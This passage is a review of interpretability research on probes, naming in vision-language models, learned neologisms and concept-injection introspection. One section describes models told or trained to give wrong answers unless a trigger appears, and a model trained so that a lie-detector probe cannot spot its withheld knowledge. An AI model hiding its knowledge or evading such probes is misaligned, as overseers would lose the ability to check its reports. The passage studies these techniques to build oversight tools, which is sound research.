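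A causal test changes the information inside a model and checks whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could detect the property.

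A probe detected with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT was evidently using parts of speech at the layer tested. It may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test couldn't detect.

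In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, and ranked these features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

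On new statements, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing a larger set of shared features changed up to 27%. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so we should expect removing them to have a somewhat larger effect. More interestingly, many of the features the probe relies on have little influence on the model's answers.

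This also makes failed attempts to steer a model harder to interpret. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested models of six sizes at eight points in training. Probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from the earliest point, while the models' own answer scores improved much later. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 cases. The model might not have used the information, or might have used a different direction. The early probes may also have found some simple feature of the prompt, since a model that has barely begun training is unlikely to know much.

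*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical hazards. A probe of a Qwen model had an AUC of 98.2%, but the best steering method got the model to catch only 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, and made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. But the reported gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its answers is misleading. The model caught 65 of 144 hazards, or 45%, so the gap appears to be the difference between an AUC and a hit rate. A strict threshold lowers the hit rate without affecting the AUC, so it may explain some of the gap.

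### Answers that a model holds back

A model may also have learned to give a wrong answer under certain conditions. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's version takes multiple-choice questions that the model normally answers correctly and finds the average difference between the model's activations for the correct option and for the others. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of that difference counts as the one the model recognises.

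Dingeto told eight models to answer incorrectly. The probe found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time for questions the models could otherwise answer, compared with 28% to 40% for questions they couldn't. Guessing would give 25%. When Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly only after a trigger in the prompt, the probe still found 85% of the correct answers when the trigger was absent. After *unlearning*, training meant to remove knowledge from a model, the score fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model couldn't answer even before unlearning. The method can therefore help distinguish withheld knowledge from lost knowledge, although further training can sometimes restore knowledge after unlearning.

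Some evidence also suggests that the model uses this direction. When Dingeto pushed the activations for a wrong option along it, Gemma 2 chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random pushes. A separate test failed to show that the model needs the direction to answer.

These results don't show that the models intended to deceive. The researchers had told or trained the models to answer incorrectly, so they already knew why the answers were wrong before they applied the probe. The probe measures only a mismatch between the option a model represents as correct and the one it gives. Common sense could produce the same mismatch on Ding and Zhang's questions, where nobody asked the models to hide anything. The trigger provides better evidence of withholding, because the answer changes with it while the correct option stays readable, but a model can follow a learned rule without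 any aim of its own.

A model can also be trained to defeat the test, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the answer. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly after the trigger, answer incorrectly without it, and keep the probe from detecting the difference. Without the trigger, the probe did no better than on unknown questions, although the model answered 71% of the questions correctly with it.

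## Experiments that teach a model new names

If a model leaves out a distinction because it lacks a word for it, teaching the model a word should help. Shahgir and colleagues tried this with unnamed squiggles. They first measured how much worse vision-language models (VLMs) are at matching things that lack familiar names than things that have them.

### Matching with and without names

In Shahgir and colleagues' matching task, the model has to find the counterpart of a reference point among four candidates, labelled A to D. For a *direct answer*, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that the next thing it wrote was a letter. For a *step-by-step answer*, they let the model reason in writing first, then used a second language model to extract the first model's chosen letter. As a third measure, they used their similarity probe and kept the score from the best layer.

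The photographs came from SPair-71k, a collection in which matching parts are marked on pairs of similar objects, such as two bicycles. The team sorted the parts by hand into those with a well-known name, such as a pedal, and those without one, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem. There were more than 11,000 questions about each kind of part. For a more controlled test, they drew ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and a set of random squiggles.

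The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3VL. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last column gives the gap between the probe and the direct answer, whereas Shahgir and colleagues measure the gap between the probe and the better of the two answers.

| Model and items | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Probe | Gap to better answer | Gap to direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, named parts | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% | 11.3 | 32.1 |
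| 2B, unnamed parts | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| 8B, named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| 8B, unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 | 21.3 |
| 2B, common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 2.7 | 45.9 |
| 2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 8B, common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 | 29.0 |

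By the team's measure, the gap is clearly wider for things without names. InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B are exceptions. InternVL3.5-2B has a gap of 22.8 points for named parts and 17.4 for unnamed ones, and Gemma 3 4B has gaps of 12.3 and 8.4. Shahgir and colleagues argue that these small models lack the basic ability for the task, so names can't help them much. This is plausible, because the two models' direct answers about named parts were right only 28.1% and 25.7% of the time.

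The last column shows that, for Qwen3VL-2B, a name narrows the gap only if the model can write it down before answering. The model matched 97.3% of the common shapes when it could write "star" and then look for another star. When it had to answer directly, it matched only 54.1%, and its gap was almost the same for common shapes as for squiggles.

Larger models seem to use names without writing them. Seven of the eight models the team tested on shapes had a wider gap for squiggles even when they answered directly. But on photographs, only two of eight models had a gap more than one point wider for unnamed parts when they answered directly. Several of the others were close to guessing on both kinds of part, which left little room for a difference. Zhang found no wider gap for squiggles with a probe at the answer position, so the size of the effect also depends on the probe.

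Writing out its reasoning could make a model less accurate when it had no name for what it was shown. Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles fell from 57.1% to 37.7% when it reasoned step by step. In one example, Qwen3VL-2B described a squiggle as a tangle with a "roof-like" top and matched that feature to the wrong candidate. In another, it described two points on a car as being at "the top of the rear window", although one was at the bottom. English has a phrase for the bottom of a window, so this error came from a wrong description, not a missing name.

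### Named things are also familiar things

The named items also tended to be easier to tell apart. Qwen3VL-8B's step-by-step answers were 17.4 points worse for unnamed parts than for named ones, but the probe was also 7 points worse. Greater visual difficulty, as measured by the probe, therefore leaves about 10 points of the gap unexplained.

The same problem is clearer with faces. The researchers compared celebrities that each model could identify with invented people, using the same image generator for both. The gap was wider for the invented people in all five models, but in Qwen3VL-8B the difference was less than one point (8.4 for invented people and 7.6 for celebrities). The probe's score fell from 92.8% for celebrities to 74.1% for invented people.

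Shahgir and colleagues also asked models to find a painting in the same style as another. Qwen3VL-8B's step-by-step answers were right 73.0% of the time for painters it could name and 37.2% for painters it couldn't, while the probe's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.2%. A model has probably seen many more pictures by Monet than by a painter it can't name, and those pictures could have taught it to recognise his style as well as his name. Comparing existing things therefore can't separate the effect of knowing a name from the effect of having seen more examples.

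### Measuring how distinct the labels are

To see whether the models form names internally, Shahgir and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of each shape and collected the top word for each token. They then compared the sets of words for every pair of shapes in an image, using the *Jaccard distance*:

distance = 1 − (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

Suppose the tokens of one shape give "star", "pointed" and "five", and those of another give "circle", "round" and "five". One of the five distinct words is in both sets, so the distance is 0.8. If both shapes gave the same words, the distance would be 0.

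In both models the team examined, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3VL-8B, common shapes and celebrities had higher average distances than squiggles and strangers from the fourth layer onwards. But in Gemma the words make little sense before about layer 30, so only its later layers are informative.

The distance measures how different the words are, even if they are wrong. One token of a squiggle gave the word "legs", which would count as a distinct label if no other shape shared it. A star and a circle also look less alike than two tangled squiggles, so their words would probably differ more even if the model never used the words to match shapes. The measure is more useful for comparing the same squiggles before and after a model learns their names.

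### Names for ten squiggles

Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B a name for each of ten squiggles. Some versions of the models learned ordinary nouns such as "brick" and "anchor", others learned first names such as "John" and "Mary", and others learned random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

The lessons used one image at a time, with at most two shapes in it. The model had to name a shape, answer questions like "Is this a cup?", choose the right name from a list, or say which of two shapes was the arrow. In the test, it had to match shapes across two images, which it had never done in the lessons. The table shows its direct answers.

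| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| First names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| Probe before training | 74.2% | 91.7% |

Every set of names helped, and the improvement in Qwen was very large. After learning ordinary nouns, Qwen could reason in writing that the reference shape and candidate D were both stacks of bricks, so the answer was D. The average Jaccard distance also rose, in the same order as Qwen's accuracy.

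However, the training evidently changed how Qwen represented the squiggles, as well as giving it words for them. The models saw the same ten squiggles repeatedly, in many altered versions, and had to tell them apart to answer correctly. When Shahgir and colleagues repeated the probe afterwards, it performed better at every layer of Qwen. The improvement in even the earliest layers suggests that some of the change was visual.

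Training changed both what the model represents and what it reports, which also explains how Qwen's answers could reach 86.0% when the original probe reached only 74.2%. The original probe is therefore the wrong measure for the trained model. In this respect, the models resemble Steels and Belpaeme's agents more than those in the Category Game.

The choice of names mattered a lot, which it shouldn't have if familiarity with the squiggles were the whole explanation. Qwen did best with ordinary nouns and worst with random strings, while Gemma did best with random strings. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the length of the names may matter, since an ordinary noun is one token and a random string is nearly five. Some names may have been easier to learn than others, in which case the models would also have learned to tell the squiggles apart to different degrees.

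A useful control would be to train a model on the same pictures with questions that don't require it to identify the squiggle, such as its colour. A stricter control would require the model to tell the squiggles apart without giving each its own name. If training with names improved the model more than either control did, that would be much better evidence that the names themselves helped.

### Learning to compare without names

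Shahgir and colleagues also trained the original models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 image pairs of medium-complexity squiggles. They then tested the models on shapes they hadn't seen, including mazes, whose straight lines and right angles look nothing like squiggles. The table gives direct answers from Qwen3VL-2B.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New squiggles of the same complexity | 28.8% | 98.7% |
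| Most complex squiggles | 28.7% | 61.4% |
| Simplest mazes | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| Most complex mazes | 24.0% | 62.8% |
| Strangers' faces | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| Named parts in photographs | 36.6% | 52.3% |
| Unnamed parts in photographs | 32.4% | 38.1% |

A model that had memorised a label for each training shape would have no label for a maze. The trained model was also more accurate than the one that learned ordinary nouns, even though its Jaccard distance was lower. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient to close the gap but not necessary, because a model can also learn to compare what it sees directly. The claim that names are not necessary is well supported, but the claim that they are sufficient is too strong for Gemma, which still scored far below its original probe whatever names it learned.

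The logit lens only finds labels that correspond to words, so it can't rule out that the model has developed an internal code for shapes that no token expresses. But such a code would still let the model match shapes without a shared vocabulary, so the lack of a word wouldn't explain its earlier difficulty.

In the photographs, named parts gained 15.7 points and unnamed parts only 5.7. A purely visual skill should have helped unnamed parts at least as much, so it is uncertain what the training taught. The model may also have learned the routine of finding the reference, checking four candidates and giving a letter, and could then make better use of names it already had. The pattern was reversed for faces, where strangers gained 19.3 points and celebrities 12.7.

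The training also improved Qwen's answers when the researchers asked it to describe small changes between two scenes in its own words. Another model scored these descriptions, and the average rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10. Learning to pick a letter can't explain this modest gain.

These results narrow the missing-word explanation. The gap between common shapes and squiggles is good evidence that many VLMs rely on names. But Qwen did better after training on matching, which taught it no new words, than after training on any set of names. Qwen lacked a way to use visual information it already had, and Zhang found the same by retraining a few attention heads.

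### Adding a word and changing nothing else

A cleaner experiment would add a name without changing the model's perception. This is possible because a language model looks up each token in a table of *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. Researchers can add a row for a new word and train only that row, keeping the model's other parameters *frozen*, or unchanged.

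Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two sizes of Qwen3-VL two new nouns for an invented creature, one for pictures of a single creature and one for pictures of several. The captions were identical apart from the noun, as in "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]". The models couldn't see the spelling, including the final "s", so only the pictures showed which noun was plural.

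The researchers then tested the new nouns in sentences without pictures. The models chose the correct verb form, such as "jumps" or "jump", more often than chance, even with up to three distracting nouns between the new noun and the verb. They were less accurate than with real nouns. In the smaller model, training had moved the new nouns' embeddings towards those of real singular and plural nouns, and training on pictures had moved them further than training on text.

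The models' visual features couldn't have changed, so the new words must have been linked to a distinction that the models already represented. That distinction was easy to learn because English grammar marks it in almost every sentence. The experiment shows that a new word can connect a picture to existing linguistic knowledge, but not that it can express something the language has no way to express.

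The same method would make a good test for squiggles. If everything except ten new embeddings were frozen, the activations for the images and the probe's score would stay the same. If the model then matched squiggles better by writing their names, the improvement would have to come from the names.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems need new shared words, or *neologisms*, because they categorize the world differently. One of their examples is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players and may have reflected a pattern that people had no concept for. In chess, researchers have extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine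 concepts.

They also think new words would guard against wishful interpretation. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded researchers that the unit might differ from the human idea of sentiment in ways they hadn't yet discovered.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that existing words may be able to describe anything in combination, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to build on. Without the word "house", for example, English couldn't have formed "houseboat". This is a good argument for inventing words, but in making it they concede that a missing word needn't make a distinction impossible to report.

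Researchers trained single embeddings to serve as new words for a frozen Gemma 2B model, to show how a new word might work. One of these words stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model guessed 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target in 100 guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

Another word was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma rated several of its answers to each question from 1 to 5, and the word was trained on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 by its own ratings when it was asked for something "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for something "extremely not" good. The difference is small, and the comparison doesn't show that the new word captures anything the English word "good"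 doesn't.

### How a frozen model learns a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B. For each of seven concepts, such as flattery or very short answers, they added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions. They paired an answer that showed the concept with one of the model's usual answers, then adjusted the new word's embedding to favour the first.

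Let C be the change in the log probability of the chosen answer since training began, and R the change for the rejected one. The training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, for example 0.2. The loss starts at about 1.39. Making the rejected answer less likely (R = −5, C = 0) lowers it to 1.01, but making the chosen answer more likely (C = 5, R = 0) lowers it to 0.63. The second term is there because the first alone would let both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further.

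Hewitt and colleagues measured how far the new word shifted the model's answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the difference between its usual answers and those examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the short examples averaged 90. With the new word, its answers averaged 54 words, a reduction equal to 105% of the difference. The average across the seven concepts was 92%.

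### Asking the model what its word means

Gemma could sometimes define a new word even though its training never included a definition. Hewitt and colleagues call this *self-verbalisation*. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma replied that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can easily make up a definition, so the researchers checked each one with a *plug-in test*, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's definition and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They did this for single synonyms and for longer descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after reading Gemma's replies to twelve questions about the word. The percentages show how much of the change in answers each one reproduced. The second column gives the existing word whose embedding the researchers used as a starting point.

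| Concept | Starting word | First synonym | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | accurate | statement | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched | 103% | 100% | 33% |
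| Refusal | single | ineffective | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | small | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions did well, averaging 83%, but they may not all come from Gemma's knowledge of the word. The twelve questions also asked for an answer in the new style, so many of the replies displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. The replies about the flattery word, for example, were full of compliments. Gemini could have written its description by observing that behaviour, as an outsider would, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word "like". They could check by giving Gemini only ordinary answers in the new style, without definitions, and seeing whether its descriptions worked equally well.

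An inaccurate description can also pass the plug-in test. The training examples for the "wrong answers" word came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini's description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage. When the model followed it, its answers scored even higher for wrongness than the training examples, because a random string is not a correct answer. Passing the test shows that a description has the right effect on one score, but not that it is accurate.

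The synonyms are even less convincing. For the word that meant "use 'like' a lot", Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which are synonyms of the starting word. For the word that meant short answers, it offered "exact" and "precise", which are close to "accurate", and asking for an "accurate" answer already reproduced 27% of the difference. Some of what Gemma reported was probably left over from the embedding's earlier meaning.

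A few synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call *machine-only synonyms*, seemed to work for models but not for people. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer, after claiming that the word was Ancient Greek for "not". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so not every odd request has this effect. Testing a larger set of unrelated words would show how unusual "lack" is.

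All seven concepts have ordinary English descriptions, because Hewitt and colleagues used such descriptions to generate the examples. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can find existing words for a new token, which is easier than describing something English has no words for. In a separate experiment, one new word stood for a less familiar concept: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to its usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. The researchers did not run the plug-in test on a definition of that word, which would have been a more interesting case.

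### Using a word without being able to define it

Later experiments produced both good and bad definitions. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The model gave sensible synonyms, including "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. Both embeddings started from "general", so the starting word can't explain the synonyms. But when they asked the model to describe the children's word, it sometimes invented words, such as "Poornessily".

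The new words had no clear advantage over plain English. For short answers, an ordinary instruction reproduced 94.8% of the difference, compared with 95.5% for the new words. For children's answers, the instruction reproduced 85.7% and the new words 69.2%. A learned word may be more useful for something that is hard to put in an instruction. *Skill Neologisms (2026)* proposes training words for whole skills that a model could then combine.

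Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught words to three larger models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters. One of the words stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. The training included requests for a reckless answer and questions about the word, such as whether a given answer showed the quality it named or which of two answers showed more of it. The frozen models learned to answer these two kinds of question with at least 93% accuracy. They had more difficulty producing the word as the name for a reckless answer, and Gemma's accuracy was only 44% to 65% for the sports and finance words.

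The form of the training affected what the models learned. In a pilot study on smaller models, Africa and Holmes also taught new words using only requests of the form "Give me a ~ answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had. In 11 of 12 cases, the models couldn't reliably use the word to recognise the concept in someone else's answer. A model can therefore learn to follow requests that use a word without learning to apply the word as a label.

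Africa and Holmes then asked each large model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym of the sports word. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but 10 of its answers were "risky", "careless" or "negligence". OLMo mostly answered "entity", "object" or "thing", which reflects the starting word, "thing". Gemma's most common answers were "understand", "lied" and "succeed", which have nothing to do with danger, even though it could use the word to tell reckless advice from sensible advice almost perfectly. Longer answers might have been more accurate, as they were in the plug-in tests.

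## What models say about their own internal states

A model's report about its own activations is harder to check than its definition of a newly learned word, which researchers can compare with the examples they used to teach it. Human writing is full of descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on it can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addresses this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model what it detects.

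### Injecting a concept

Lindsey calls the method *concept injection*. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey enters "Tell me about bread" and records the model's activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector, v, that is mostly specific to bread. Lindsey then adds this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model processes an unrelated prompt:

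h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations, and α sets the strength of the injection.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. To succeed, the model has to reply coherently, claim a detection before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". A model that began with "I am thinking about" could finish the sentence with "bread" without having detected anything, and then infer from its own text that something was odd.

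At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain its success. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, did best, but they date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

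Failures were far more common than successes. In one trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Even successful replies may include invented details. Opus 4.1 described a vector for text in capital letters as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the experiment can verify only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly, not details like this.

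Lindsey also injected vectors that have no obvious name. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. It detected reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones, and gave them names like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" in no clear pattern. A missing word could be the problem here, since the model may have detected a state that no word describes. But we can't tell whether a name like "Pennsylvania" is wrong, because nobody knows what a reversed vector for "bread" means.

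### Models that guess "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 English nouns. They excluded incoherent replies and averaged the results over several injection strengths. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of the injections and named up to 13.9% correctly. These peaks came from injections at different layers (30 and 70), so the gap between them doesn't measure how often Qwen detected a concept without naming it. Llama detected up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%, both at layer 30.

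Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials. A model with a 10% false alarm rate would give no false alarms in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

Some of Qwen's detections probably reflect a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, so the bias explains only part of the result.

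When Qwen reported detecting an injected concept but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the words the researchers had injected. Llama's also tended to be more common words. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word".

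Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning a model can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

All 821 concepts are common English nouns, so the model's vocabulary is clearly not the obstacle. But its default guesses don't rule out some access to the content. People recall a poorly remembered colour as closer to the centre of its category. Similarly, a model with weak evidence for "dynasty" might say "apple" because only strong evidence overrides the default. Asking the model to choose from a list would be a better test, since it could then use weak evidence.

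### Separating detection from naming

In the standard prompt, the researcher explains the experiment and the model replies "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." The models never claimed a detection without an injection, as they would have if they judged by the oddness of their own text. With an injection, this priming improved naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain was 17.7 percentage points in naming (from 6.1% to 23.8%) and 11.4 points in detection (from 22.7% to 34.1%).

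A reply counts as naming the injection correctly only if it also claims to detect one. So if a hint improves naming more than detection, the model must have correctly named some injections that it would have detected without the hint but named wrongly. The experiment therefore shows that a hint can supply the name without also causing the detection. This isn't very surprising, because the hint contains the answer, and it doesn't show where the name comes from when there is no hint.

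In Qwen's replies, wrong guesses of the concept appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald think the continuing injection gradually pushes the reply towards the concept. They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected it at layer 50 or later.

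However, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept when the injection was at layers 20 to 40. That range includes the layers where Qwen's detections were most specific to itself. Its correct guesses at those layers can't have depended on the injection continuing, although the earlier injection may have had lasting effects.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer separation between representation and report in Gemma 3 27B. Some features of the model's activations, which the paper calls *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say "yes". When the team reset the most important gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

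Macar and colleagues also made the model begin its reply by claiming that it had detected a thought, which left it only to name the concept. It named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. The model can therefore name some concepts even when its default answer is "No". They consider naming the less interesting ability, because adding a vector for "bread" can make a model write "bread" without recognizing anything about its own state.

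Some of the reluctance seems to come from training models to refuse requests. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

For 419 concepts with single-token names, Macar and colleagues calculated how strongly each concept's vector promotes its own name. The strength of this effect correlated with the vector's position along the direction that separates detected concepts from undetected ones (0.605). Concepts strongly linked to a word may therefore be easier to detect. But position along that direction explains only 31% of the variation in detection rates, and the researchers rejected alignment with output words as an explanation for detection. All 419 concepts had names, so the comparison can't show what happens with concepts without names.

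### A "yes" that disappears before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text, because the injection had ended and the model had written nothing during it.

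With a basic prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model almost always denied an injection. The team then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier internal states. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The document made the answer more sensitive to the injection, beyond any change in the decision threshold. A fixed shift in the logits large enough to raise false alarms from 0.2% to 0.8% would have raised correct detections only to about 1.2%.

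The logit lens shows that the denial arises in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest at around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. This difference then fell sharply in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern on trials where their two models denied an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, but they didn't test this.

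The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the results don't show that explaining introspection generally helps. Qwen was most accurate, at 84%, when the researchers asked whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text instead of an explanation.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations for why the vaguer question succeeds. It may avoid triggering a trained denial, or the word "salient" may be closer than "injected" to what the model represents. The second explanation would be a kind of vocabulary problem, but with the wording of the question, since the model only needs to answer "yes" or "no".

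### Choosing from nine concepts

To test whether the model retained the content of the injection, the team gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read the probability of each number with the logit lens. If the model identified the concept perfectly, its choice would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information about the concept. Its choice carried 0.61 bits with the basic prompt and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document, which is roughly the information in a clue that narrows nine candidates to four.

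With the best prompt, which gave 1.66 bits, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The last two are familiar English words, so having a well-known name isn't enough for the model to identify a concept.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept survives, but deny that this shows introspection. The effects of an injection may persist in the model's stored activations without the model recognising them. Someone who has just walked past a bakery may choose a pastry from a menu without having noticed the smell. Similarly, a trace of "death" could draw the model's attention to that item on the list and make the model more likely to answer with its number.

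Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit in a revised version of their paper. They note that shuffling the list rules out a simple tendency to write the concept's name, but not a lingering trace of the concept. The model's choice from the list was also most informative when the prompt left it unable to tell injections from controls, so it could pick out the concept without being able to say that anything had happened.

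The two sides still disagree mostly about what "access" means. When the model chooses from the list of names, information about the concept can influence its choice, so a wrong guess in a free answer doesn't prove that the content is missing. But this influence doesn't show that the model recognises the concept as part of its own state.

### Unusual states and injected states

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's experiment, every injected trial is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations.

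Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. That alone is weak evidence, because the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt. With that option added, Llama was close to chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues argue that these reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular, though they don't conclude that models can't introspect. They add that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model introspects, since a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Showing introspection in a strong sense would require evidence that the model represents something about its own representations.

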